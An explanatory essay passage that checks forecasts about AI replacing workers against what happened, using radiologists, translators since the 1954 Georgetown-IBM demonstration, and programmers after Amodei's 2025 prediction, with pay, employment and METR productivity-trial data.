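The advice is much easier to judge. The American figures here come mainly from Mousa, Lohr's *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025), and Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026).

| Measure | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active radiologists | Up about 10% in ten years | 2026 | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
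| Radiologists at the Mayo Clinic | Up 55%, to more than 400 | 2016–2025 | Lohr |
| Training posts on offer | 1,208, a record, up 4% in a year | 2025 | Mousa |
| Average pay | $571,000, up 9% in a year | 2025 | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Job advertisements | 7,469, of which 1,470 had been open for over 60 days | May 2026 | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Caseloads | Up 25% | 2018 to early 2025 | Quiroz-Gutierrez |

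Mousa puts average pay in 2025 lower, at $520,000, which was over 48% more than in 2015 before adjusting for inflation. If pay rose 9% to $571,000, it was about $524,000 the year before, so Mousa's figure is probably for 2024.

The Mayo Clinic is a rich and growing institution, so its 55% increase is weak evidence about the country as a whole. The national increase of 10% is modest, and caseloads grew faster, so patients waited longer. The time outpatients waited for someone to interpret their scans more than doubled between 2014 and 2023, according to a study cited in Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026).

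If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice and taken no trainees from 2017, the first missing class would have finished its five or six years of training in 2022 or 2023. By the end of 2026 the country would have lacked four or five classes, each of perhaps a thousand doctors or slightly more, on top of the vacancies it already had. The advice was bad even if AI takes over most image reading in the 2030s.

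### Why hospitals still needed radiologists

Most of the tools were too narrow to do a radiologist's reading. A typical product checks one type of scan for one thing, such as a chest CT for lung nodules. Mousa notes that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of scans. A radiologist who wanted AI help with an ordinary day's work would have to switch between dozens of products, and somebody would have to check what each one flags. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can in some ways slow radiologists down.

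American rules then kept a doctor in the process. The maker of software that assists a doctor has only to show the FDA that it performs as well as products already on the market. The maker of software that works alone must also prove that it will reject any scan it can't read reliably. IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, met that standard, but only for adults with no earlier diagnosis of the disease and two sharp images. A company that retrains its model needs new approval. The public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, so a hospital that let software sign its reports would lose that income.

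It would also take on the legal risk. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and a software fault can repeat the same error in many patients before anyone notices. Malpractice insurers commonly limit their cover to readings that a physician has reviewed. One of them, Berkley, offers a policy clause called the "Absolute AI Exclusion". The maker of IDx-DR dealt with this by promising to compensate clinics that followed its instructions for the software's mistakes.

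Rules and insurance can't fully explain why AI hasn't spread further in radiology, because no rule stopped radiologists from using assistive tools. According to a 2024 estimate, 48% of radiologists used any AI. In a 2025 survey of people who had begun to pilot or deploy AI in radiology, only 19% reported a high degree of success. Better tools would presumably have spread further under the same rules.

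Meanwhile doctors ordered more scans. They had also done so when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. Reports came back sooner, so doctors found more reasons to order scans, and the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. No radiologists lost their jobs over the switch, according to Mousa. AI can also make more scans worthwhile. Research presented in late 2026 covered women whose mammograms were clear but whom AI rated as high-risk. Among those who then had an MRI scan, 4.8 per 1,000 went on to have a cancer that screening had caught late or missed, compared with 26.1 per 1,000 among those who did not. If hospitals act on that result, radiologists will have many more MRI scans to read.

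### How much reading time AI could save

Radiologists also advise surgeons, supervise scans, check whether a doctor has ordered the right one, teach, and sometimes treat patients directly. Researchers who followed staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. This puts a ceiling on what AI can do for their output if it only reads images. Suppose that it took over all the reading and nobody had to check it. The same work would then take 64% of the time it takes now, so output per radiologist could rise by a factor of at most

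1 / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 1.56

Hospitals would need 36% fewer radiologists if the number of scans stayed the same, but as many as before if it grew by 56%. The 60% growth between 2000 and 2008 would have been enough to offset the reduction. At the slower recent pace of 25% in about seven years, caseloads would take about 14 years to grow by 56% (1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.56).

Today's drafting tools save only a small part of reading time. If Northwestern's 15.5% saving applied to everything a radiologist reads, output would rise by about 6% (1 / (1 − 0.36 × 0.155) ≈ 1.06). At their recent growth rate, caseloads would absorb that gain in two years.

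The calculation's weak point is the figure of 36% for time spent reading scans. A reader of Mousa's article objected that the study covered only hospital staff, whereas many radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans. If a radiologist spends 80% of the day reading, AI could raise their output up to fivefold, or 1 / (1 − 0.8), and demand would be very unlikely to grow that much in a decade. The calculation is therefore much less reassuring for remote radiologists than for those in hospitals. It also assumes that AI will not speed up their other tasks.

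### Hinton's correction and Gans's defence

Hinton had the remote kind of radiologist in mind. In June 2026 he explained that he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who didn't much like people and had taken a job interpreting scans, according to a transcript of Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). John Mongan, a radiologist and AI expert in San Francisco, told The Pennsylvania Gazette for *Premature Autopsy* that the forecasters understood computer vision "but didn't really understand radiology".

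Hinton first corrected himself in a 2025 email to Lohr. He wrote that he had spoken too broadly and should have made clear that he meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and that he now expected a radiologist and AI together to interpret most images within a few years. In 2026 he called his original forecast "a bad prediction", partly because he had not foreseen that cheaper reading would lead to more scans. He still thinks AI will end up reading nearly all scans, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky cases.

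The correction is fair to the first half of what Hinton said in 2016, that deep learning would do better than radiologists, which most naturally means better at reading images. It doesn't cover the second half, his advice to stop training radiologists. That advice requires a view on what else radiologists do and how many a country needs, and Hinton gave one when he said there were plenty already. "Wrong on timing" is also a big concession, because the forecast was mainly about a date.

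Gans partly defends Hinton. He thinks the prediction was within Hinton's expertise and roughly right in direction, but the advice depended on matters Hinton knew little about. Gans has some basis for saying so, because he and his co-authors discussed Hinton's statement at the time in *Prediction Machines*, a book on the economics of AI. They listed five jobs that would remain for humans in medical imaging, at least in the short and medium term, including choosing which image to take and overruling the machine. They left open whether radiologists or other specialists would do these jobs.

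Gans goes further, arguing that people in other jobs should be more confident because radiologists were unusually exposed to AI and are thriving. This argument is less convincing because payment rules and insurers that require a physician have protected radiologists, and many workers have no similar protection. Radiologists have also mostly faced tools that look for one thing at a time, and those tools are changing.

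### The 2026 dispute over replacement

Mitchell Katz runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. On 25 March 2026 he told a panel that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if the hospitals were ready to take on the regulations. He wanted AI to do the first read of mammograms and radiologists to check only the abnormal ones. Two other hospital chiefs supported him, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*. One of them, David Lubarsky, said his system's AI was better than human beings, and that for women not at high risk a negative result was wrong about 3 times in 10,000.

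Three errors in 10,000 is less impressive than it sounds. In MASAI, about 8 women in 1,000 had a cancer found at screening or before the next screening, so declaring every woman healthy without looking would be wrong about 80 times in 10,000. Three errors would be far fewer, but to show that the AI beats radiologists, Lubarsky would need the radiologists' error rate for the same women over the same period.

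Radiologists responded angrily. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, told Radiology Business that reading by AI alone "would immediately result in patient harm and death". Doctors Council (2026), the union that represents doctors in Katz's hospitals, called on management to "value healers over algorithms". Jack Brunner, head of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, disputed the financial case in a talk covered by AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. He said radiologists' labour takes up less than 1% of his department's $9.2 billion budget. Replacing all of them would save less than $92 million a year, while the department expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years. The savings would not rescue the budget, as Brunner says, but a public hospital would hardly turn down tens of millions of dollars. A better financial objection concerns who pays for mistakes. Seth, in *Replacing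 radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, points out that vendors disclaim responsibility for diagnoses, which could leave the hospital, the doctor and the vendor disputing who is liable. Seth is a radiologist and an executive at Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists, so he gains if they keep their jobs.

Neither side had trial evidence for exactly what Katz proposed. MASAI removed one of two radiologists from most readings. In American clinics, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, and Katz would remove that one whenever the AI found nothing wrong. The Norwegian calculation is closer to his plan, and it suggests that such a system would save a lot of work and miss a small share of cancers. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on whether the women would otherwise have a mammogram read by a radiologist or no mammogram at all, and Katz argued that AI could widen access to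 screening. On present evidence, his claim is plausible for screening mammograms but unsupported for "a great deal" of radiologists, since most of their work is something else.

### Whether the forecast reduced the supply of radiologists

Hinton's forecast may have worsened the shortage that proved him wrong by discouraging medical students from entering radiology. The evidence for this is thin. A young doctor writing in The New Republic, who was in college in 2016, called Hinton's words "consequential" and remembered the late 2010s as full of articles about the end of radiology. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that talk of AI replacing radiologists may put students off.

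The record number of training posts in 2025 doesn't show whether the forecast deterred students from radiology, because it measures how many places hospitals offered, not how many students wanted them. Reincke describes radiology as one of the most competitive specialties. As long as hospitals fill all their posts, a drop in applications changes who becomes a radiologist but not how many people do. The shortage also has other likely causes, including an ageing population, burnout and the growth in scans. To find out whether the forecast had an effect, a researcher would have to compare applications and unfilled posts in radiology before and after 2016 with those in specialties without such forecasts.

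## Translation: a forecast of 1954 and its late fulfilment

In January 1954 Leon Dostert, who ran the language institute at Georgetown University, predicted that computers would translate important kinds of text within five years. He was wrong by decades. But once machine translation was good enough, people adopted it much faster than hospitals have adopted AI, which Geoffrey Hinton predicted would outdo radiologists within ten years. Few translators had the payment rules and insurance terms that protected radiologists, and some have lost work.

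### The Georgetown–IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English a few seconds later. Hutchins recounts in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that the story reached front pages across the United States. The system had 250 dictionary entries (word stems and endings) and six rules. IBM's press release mentioned more than sixty sentences. Most were short statements about organic chemistry, but journalists preferred general ones such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech".

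The computer used number codes on each dictionary entry to choose which rule to apply. The Russian stem *ugl-*, for example, can belong to the word for "angle" or "coal". The program checked the code on the ending that followed, and so translated *ugla* as "angle" and *uglya* as "coal". Another rule reversed the order of neighbouring words.

Dostert admitted that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. But he said that "five, perhaps three, years hence", machine translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact." People often retell this as a promise to solve translation within five years, which leaves out the "may well" and the limit to certain areas. Some newspapers were already less careful in 1954, and one reported that IBM and Georgetown expected machines to translate all languages within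 a few years.

Dostert also estimated that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. That is 80 times the demonstration's vocabulary with only about 17 times as many rules, so he must have expected most new words to behave like the old ones.

The demonstration gave him and his audience little reason to doubt this, because the team had built the system around the sentences it would translate. Hutchins (2004) went through the codes and found that many sentences were fixed patterns with different nouns in the slots, such as "Iron is obtained out of ore" and "Copper is obtained out of ore". None of the sentences was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause. The dictionary gave each Russian entry at most two English equivalents, and the rules used only neighbouring entries as context. Within these limits the English was impressively idiomatic, and observers naturally assumed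 that a bigger dictionary would produce more translations of the same quality.

A ride in a driverless car can mislead a passenger in a similar way, but the passenger sees whatever happens on the street, whereas Dostert's team had chosen every case in its demonstration. One of Dostert's aims was to attract money, and in 1956 he got a large grant, officially from the National Science Foundation but in fact from the CIA. His enlarged team studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

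### The ALPAC report

A machine was translating Russian for the US Air Force by 1959, the last year of Dostert's forecast. It looked up words and phrases among 170,000 translations stored on an optical disc. If Dostert was forecasting only deployment in one important area, he was arguably right. But such translations needed heavy correction, and in 1964 the government appointed a committee of seven scientists, known as ALPAC, to review the field.

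ALPAC reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The committee found no shortage of translators in the United States and saw no predictable prospect of useful machine translation. It recommended basic research on language and better tools for human translators. The government then drastically cut its funding for machine translation.

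One of ALPAC's main arguments was unfair. The committee pointed out that the 1954 output had needed no editing while the output of later Georgetown systems did, as though the field had gone backwards. Hutchins explains that the later systems, unlike the 1954 one, had to translate texts that nobody had written for them. ALPAC was also too pessimistic about rough translation. The Air Force evidently found it useful enough to keep, since it moved to a new system, Systran, in 1970. But the committee's pessimism about general text proved justified for decades.

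### From rules to language models

Systems like Dostert's improved only as fast as linguists could write rules, and each new rule could conflict with old ones. Around 1990 IBM researchers tried a statistical method. Their program compared large collections of human-translated sentences, such as the English and French records of the Canadian parliament, and counted how often one phrase stood for another. It then chose the output that was both a probable translation and a probable sentence. Nobody had to write the rules, and more text gave better results. But these systems built sentences from fragments a few words long, so they often got word order and grammar wrong when related words were far apart.

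In 2016 Google switched its translation service to a neural network that processed the whole sentence before translating it. In Google's tests on simple, isolated sentences, the network made 60% fewer errors than the earlier statistical system. A year later Google introduced the transformer, a type of network that can relate each word directly to every other word. Google first used it for translation, and ChatGPT is based on it, according to Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* (2023).

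Large language models can also learn from untranslated text, which is far more plentiful than translated text, and use a whole document as context. Translation quality rose quickly after decades of slow gains because it now depended on data and computing power, which were growing much faster than the supply of rules written by linguists.

The change is visible in the subtitles of the findings from WMT, an annual conference that has compared translation systems since 2006. In the 2023 subtitle, language models were "here but not quite there yet". Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) wrote in the subtitle of *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the era of language models had arrived but translation was "not solved yet". The 2025 subtitle was "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets".

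### Quality in 2025 and 2026

Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues chose difficult texts where they could for *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025). For most languages, professional translators marked the errors in each translated passage and scored it from 0 to 100, without knowing in advance which translations would do best.

| From English into | Best AI system | Human translation |
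|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 94.2 | 88.7 |
| Chinese | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 92.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 |

The scores are comparable within a row but not between rows, because different people judged each language. Human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that had one. The AI's weaker results in Estonian and Icelandic suggest that small languages are harder for it, but the Bhojpuri result doesn't fit that pattern. For Maasai, the best AI system and the human translator both scored below 10, and the judges hardly agreed with one another, so that test is weak evidence about either.

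AI systems seem to have caught up with these human translations around 2024. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, reexamined three years of WMT evaluations in which annotators had classified every error. The human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of three in 2024. But matching these translations is a lower standard than it sounds. Depending on the language pair, 19% to 87% of the human passages contained at least one marked error, and Kocmi and colleagues caution that WMT's translators don't revise their work as thoroughly as a publisher or a court would require.

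The judges may also have worked too fast to notice the differences between good translations. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) asked 13 professional translators to judge some of the 2024 English–Russian translations again without time pressure. The translators took a median of 6.3 minutes per passage, compared with 34 seconds for WMT's judges, and found about seven times as many errors. The best AI system had a lower weighted error count than the human translation (8.2 against 9.4), but the two were nearly equal when the translators rated accuracy and fluency overall. Popov and colleagues conclude that AI may now be more accurate than people while still sounding less natural.

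Much of the evidence on newer models comes from AI judges. In *Hy-MT3*, the Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026) had two language models score translations from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 95 for translation between English and widely used languages, and the same for 64 languages with less training data. Microsoft Translator, a conventional service, scored 89 for the first group and 79 for the second. If the scores are right, the best language models now translate languages with less training data nearly as well as widely used ones.

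Automatic scores may be unreliable for small languages, however. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) used three scoring programs to select the best of many AI translations of each document. Of the 198 selections for Kazakh, 54 were in the wrong language, nearly always Russian, because the programs had scored fluent Russian above correct Kazakh.

Translation systems also make more errors on everyday texts than their high test scores suggest. Tencent found at least one accuracy problem in 56% of 5,000 real-world translations by its previous model. Its new model reduced the share with mistranslations by 43%, which still leaves many. Both models are fairly small, so the strongest systems probably do better.

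Scores also vary with the type of text. In the 2025 evaluation, the best system for Russian scored 77 on transcribed speech, which contained transcription errors, and 95 on fiction. The fiction score does not show that AI has mastered literary translation, because the text was an amateur story from a fan-fiction site and the organisers had not selected it for difficulty. Judges who count errors can also give full marks to a translation that loses the author's voice.

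The best translations may now come from people who correct a machine's draft. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an AI judge that ranked the entries in the 2026 evaluation. Machine translations that humans edited had an average rank of 1.3, while translations that humans wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The gap may instead reflect a bias in the judge toward translations that stay close to the structure of the original, as edited machine output tends to.

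### What happened to translators

Google Translate now handles about a trillion words a month for more than a billion users, according to *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026). If a full-time translator produces 50,000 words a month, that volume would take 20 million translators. Nobody, therefore, would have paid people to translate most of this text, so the volume is a poor measure of lost jobs.

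The best-known study of jobs is *Lost in translation* (2025), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes. They compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate became available as an app in 2010. Translator employment did worse in places that used Google Translate more. To check that this was not a coincidence, they also used an instrumental variable, a method that relies on differences in use that should be unrelated to the local market for translators, and the result held. They found that better machine translation also reduced employers' demand for foreign-language skills in other jobs.

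The study has limits. It measures local interest in Google Translate, which includes interest from students and tourists, and many translators work for clients in other cities. A comparison between places also can't show how many jobs the whole country lost, because it misses any effect that was the same everywhere.

A second study, *Does AI Replace Labor (yet) ?*, used a different comparison, and its results point the same way. It examines a large freelancing platform around the time Google introduced neural translation. The number of translation jobs fell considerably for the languages the new system covered, and standardised work was affected more than creative work. Some clients may have taken their work elsewhere, but that wouldn't easily explain why jobs fell for the covered languages in particular.

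Employment and pay figures suggest that translation eroded slowly as an occupation and then declined. FT Chinese's *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026) reports that growth in the number of translators and interpreters nearly stopped around 2010, that their pay began to fall relative to the average around then, and that their number has recently fallen. Machine translation was still poor in 2010, so a cheap tool may have taken new work from translators well before it could match them. In an article for Convoco, Frey and Llanos-Paredes report that the industry's revenue in the United States grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. That is a rise of 10%, but consumer prices rose by about 18%, so revenue fell in real terms.

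Fan (2026), in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*, reports a talk by Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing and cited the Chinese translation industry's 2026 report. Companies now deliver nearly 30% of translation tasks by machine alone and about 40% as machine drafts that a person corrects. About 99% of professional translators use AI. The industry's output fell in 2025, though that figure excludes technology companies that sell AI translation. The number of people who translate, about 6.9 million, is still growing by 0.9% a year.

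Routine commercial translation has lost the most value. Huxiu's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), which tells the stories of four Chinese translators, gives the usual rate as 150 to 200 yuan per thousand characters, down from 350 to 500. The earlier rate was for premium work in 2017, so the rate for ordinary work probably fell less, and the pandemic also hurt the trade. The translators also say that machines now do the cheap, simple jobs on which beginners used to learn.

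Other kinds of work have held up better:

- **Legal:** The journalist Timothy B. Lee found a strong market for human translation of legal documents in 2023, in a passage quoted by Chemjobber (2023). Mistakes can be expensive, and some courts and agencies insist that an expert human translator sign off on the text.
- **Medical:** One of the four Chinese translators, who runs a small firm, has specialised in medicine. She can charge 8,000 yuan for a day of high-level interpreting, compared with 3,500 in 2017, though her firm still earns slightly less than before the pandemic.
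- **Literary:** Peng says that no reputable Chinese publisher would print a raw machine translation. Readers of a novel pay partly for its style, where AI still seems weakest.

Even workers who keep their jobs may find them harder. Thompson (2026) reports in *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI* that interpreters at the American company LanguageLine Solutions complain of heavier workloads, erratic schedules and burnout as employers adopt AI.

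### How late the forecast came true

How wrong Dostert was depends on what he meant by translation. Free rough translation reached the general public in 1997, 38 years after his deadline, through AltaVista's Babel Fish website, which ran on Systran. If he meant work as good as an ordinary professional's, that came around 2024, about 65 years after his deadline and roughly when AI researchers had expected it in a 2016 survey. Most of that delay was due to the machines' limited ability rather than slow adoption, since the Air Force was willing to use even poor translations in 1959.

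People adopted machine translation quickly once it was good enough to use. They needed only a web browser, and in most settings no law required a qualified person to check the result. Many mistakes also did little harm. A tourist can still order dinner from a clumsily translated menu, whereas a hospital that trusts a wrong reading of a scan may harm a patient. Where translation errors are expensive, as in a contract or a court filing, clients still pay for a human translator, even though they could use the same software for almost nothing.

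## Software: forecasts that AI would write most code

The best-known forecast about software came on 10 March 2025, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. This came close to being true at Anthropic, though probably later than he predicted, but the forecast was far too early for the industry as a whole. Even so, programmers have adopted AI faster than the people in any of the earlier cases.

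### What Amodei forecast

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said of a world where AI writes 90% of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code". The first forecast came due between June and September 2025 and the second in March 2026. The second is hard to score as wrong because Amodei said only that it "may" happen.

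Amodei also expected programmers to keep specifying what an app is for, making the overall design decisions, fitting new code to existing code and judging whether a design was secure. While such work remained, he expected AI to make people more productive. He thought AI would eventually take over those tasks too, but gave no date. His dated forecast was therefore about adoption, measured by share of code, and not about programmers losing their jobs.

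Retellings of Amodei's forecast were imprecise. Fortune (2025) wrote that week that the prediction could kill thousands of jobs, and a picture caption dropped the "may" from the second part. Ten months later, Fortune (2026) reported the first deadline as "six to nine months", which would have given him until December.

Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI, had gone further in 2023, saying that there would be no programmers in five years. That forecast isn't due until 2028, but for it to come true, a profession of millions would have to disappear by then. But in the same week as Amodei's talk, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that AI might write 20% to 30% of code, not 90%. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, who had become wary of demonstrations after his perfect ride in a Google car, told an interviewer that agents able to work like an employee were about a decade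 away.

### How much code AI writes

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. No one measures the whole industry's code, so the available figures come from companies counting their own output and from surveys.

The best baseline comes from *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) and predates the forecast. Researchers trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions and ran it on 80 million contributions to GitHub, a site that stores much of the world's software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the share of the company's own code that AI writes. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* reports figures from Google's chief executive and from a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by the company Sonar. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, asked more than 15,000 professional developers about their code for *How Much Code Do Developers Really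 Let Agents Write?* (2026). Cross (2026) reports the overall result in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*.

| Whose code | Share written by AI | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions by US developers on GitHub | 30% | December 2024 | *Who is using AI to code?* |
| Sonar's respondents, including code that AI "significantly assisted" | 42% | 2025 | EconoTimes |
| Google, new code | 50%, then 75% | Autumn 2025, April 2026 | EconoTimes |
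| Most businesses other than Anthropic | 20–40% | January 2026 | Fortune |
| Anthropic, lines merged into its codebase | Over 80% | May 2026 | Anthropic |
| JetBrains' respondents | 47% | May–July 2026 | Cross |

Amodei's forecast was wrong by a wide margin for the industry as a whole. Eight to ten months after the September deadline, professional developers estimated the share of code written by AI at 47%, about half the 90% he had predicted. They were estimating from memory, but error can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Krishna's figure was about right for most businesses at the start of 2026 but too low by the summer.

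AI's share of Google's code had reached 50% around the deadline and rose to about 75% roughly six months later. If the share not written by AI kept halving at that pace, Google would pass 90% around the end of 2026, more than a year late, though two data points are a weak basis for a trend.

Even Anthropic probably missed the date if only merged code is counted. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a coding agent (a program that edits files, runs code and corrects its own mistakes with little supervision). Fifteen months later the share was over 80%. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but Anthropic explains that those estimates included scripts and experimental code, much of which never reaches a product. The merged-code figure is somewhat too low, because the company can't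 trace every line that Claude wrote and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools.

By one crude measure, the forecast may since have come true for all code, including code that nobody keeps. According to Anthropic, GitHub recorded about a billion commits, or saved changes, in 2025, an average of 19 million a week. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week. If people still made no more than 19 million of those by hand, their share was at most 7%. But a commit can be a single character or a thousand lines, and agents save their work often, so this count is a poor measure of how much useful software AI produced.

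The share of work AI does is a stricter test than the share of code it writes. At Anthropic, where the forecast did best, AI wrote 90% of the code by the loosest count and over 80% of the code the company kept. But in September 2026 the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

### METR's randomised trial

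AI can write most of a program without saving the programmer any time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran the best-known experiment on this between February and June 2025, as Amodei's deadline approached. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment, which recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

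The developers listed 246 real tasks from these projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took two hours on average. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Because this happened after the developers had chosen the tasks, they couldn't save the easy ones for AI. METR paid them $150 an hour, and most recorded their screens. When they could use AI, they mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available.

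| Who | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | 38% less |
| The developers, forecast | 24% less |
| The developers, looking back afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% more time. The raw difference between the 136 tasks with AI and the 110 without was larger, at 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, so Becker and colleagues corrected for this using the developers' own forecasts of difficulty.

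The recordings showed that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes: the developers expected too much of AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down.

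Inexperience with Cursor doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. More than half of the developers had never used it, but those who had used it slowed down by a similar amount, and the others didn't clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours. The setting is a more important limitation, because experts working on code they had known for years were about the hardest people for AI to help. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code. With only 16 developers, the size of the slowdown is also uncertain.

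The developers' mistake about their own speed is probably the more lasting result. Even after doing the work, they misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points, so surveys that ask programmers how much faster AI has made them need independent checks. Counting lines of code can also mislead. When developers in the trial could use AI, they produced 47% more lines per hour of forecast task time, even though they took longer to finish.

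### What METR measured later

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. An independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a 6% reduction in time overall and 12% on the tasks where developers had expected AI to help most.

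METR doesn't trust these numbers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. A pay cut to $50 an hour also put people off. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks he or she was randomly assigned to do without AI.

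Suppose a developer has ten tasks that normally take equally long, and AI halves the time for three of them but makes no difference to the other seven. AI would save 15% of the total time, but if the developer keeps those three tasks out of the experiment, it will appear to save nothing. Becker and colleagues therefore think their estimates are probably too low, and that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, but they call their data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the speedup.

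METR has since tried other methods, each with its own bias:

- **Transcripts:** METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its own staff and estimate how long the work would have taken by hand. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times as long. METR treats these as rough upper limits, because people turn to AI for the tasks it does well and also use it for things they would otherwise never have bothered to do.
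- **Survey:** METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their work in early 2026. Typical answers were that AI let them work three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own employees, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value.
- **Fixed task:** For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours making a program run faster, with either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This shows how quickly the tools are improving, but nobody in the experiment worked without AI.

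Faster coding also adds less to total output when people have other work to do. METR (2026) models this for researchers. If *β* is the share of time they spent coding before AI, *g* is how many times faster AI makes the coding, and *σ* measures how easily extra code can substitute for other work, total output rises by a factor of

*U* = [*β* × *g*^(*σ* − 1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ* − 1))

Someone who spent half the day coding and now codes four times as fast would produce 2.5 times as much if extra code is a good substitute for other work (*σ* = 2). If each project needs code and other work in fixed proportions (*σ* close to 0), they would produce only 1.6 times as much, and even instant coding would at most double their output. Radiologists face the same kind of limit because they do much besides read scans. METR doesn't know which value of *σ* is right for AI research, so it tests a range.

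### Output and quality in 2026

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI raises productivity depend heavily on the measure. By the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a March poll, the median estimate from 130 research staff was that AI let them produce about four times as much, which the company also thinks is somewhat too high.

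METR then spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check these findings. Doubling the pace of research would still transform the company's work, but much less than one might expect from the eightfold rise in code.

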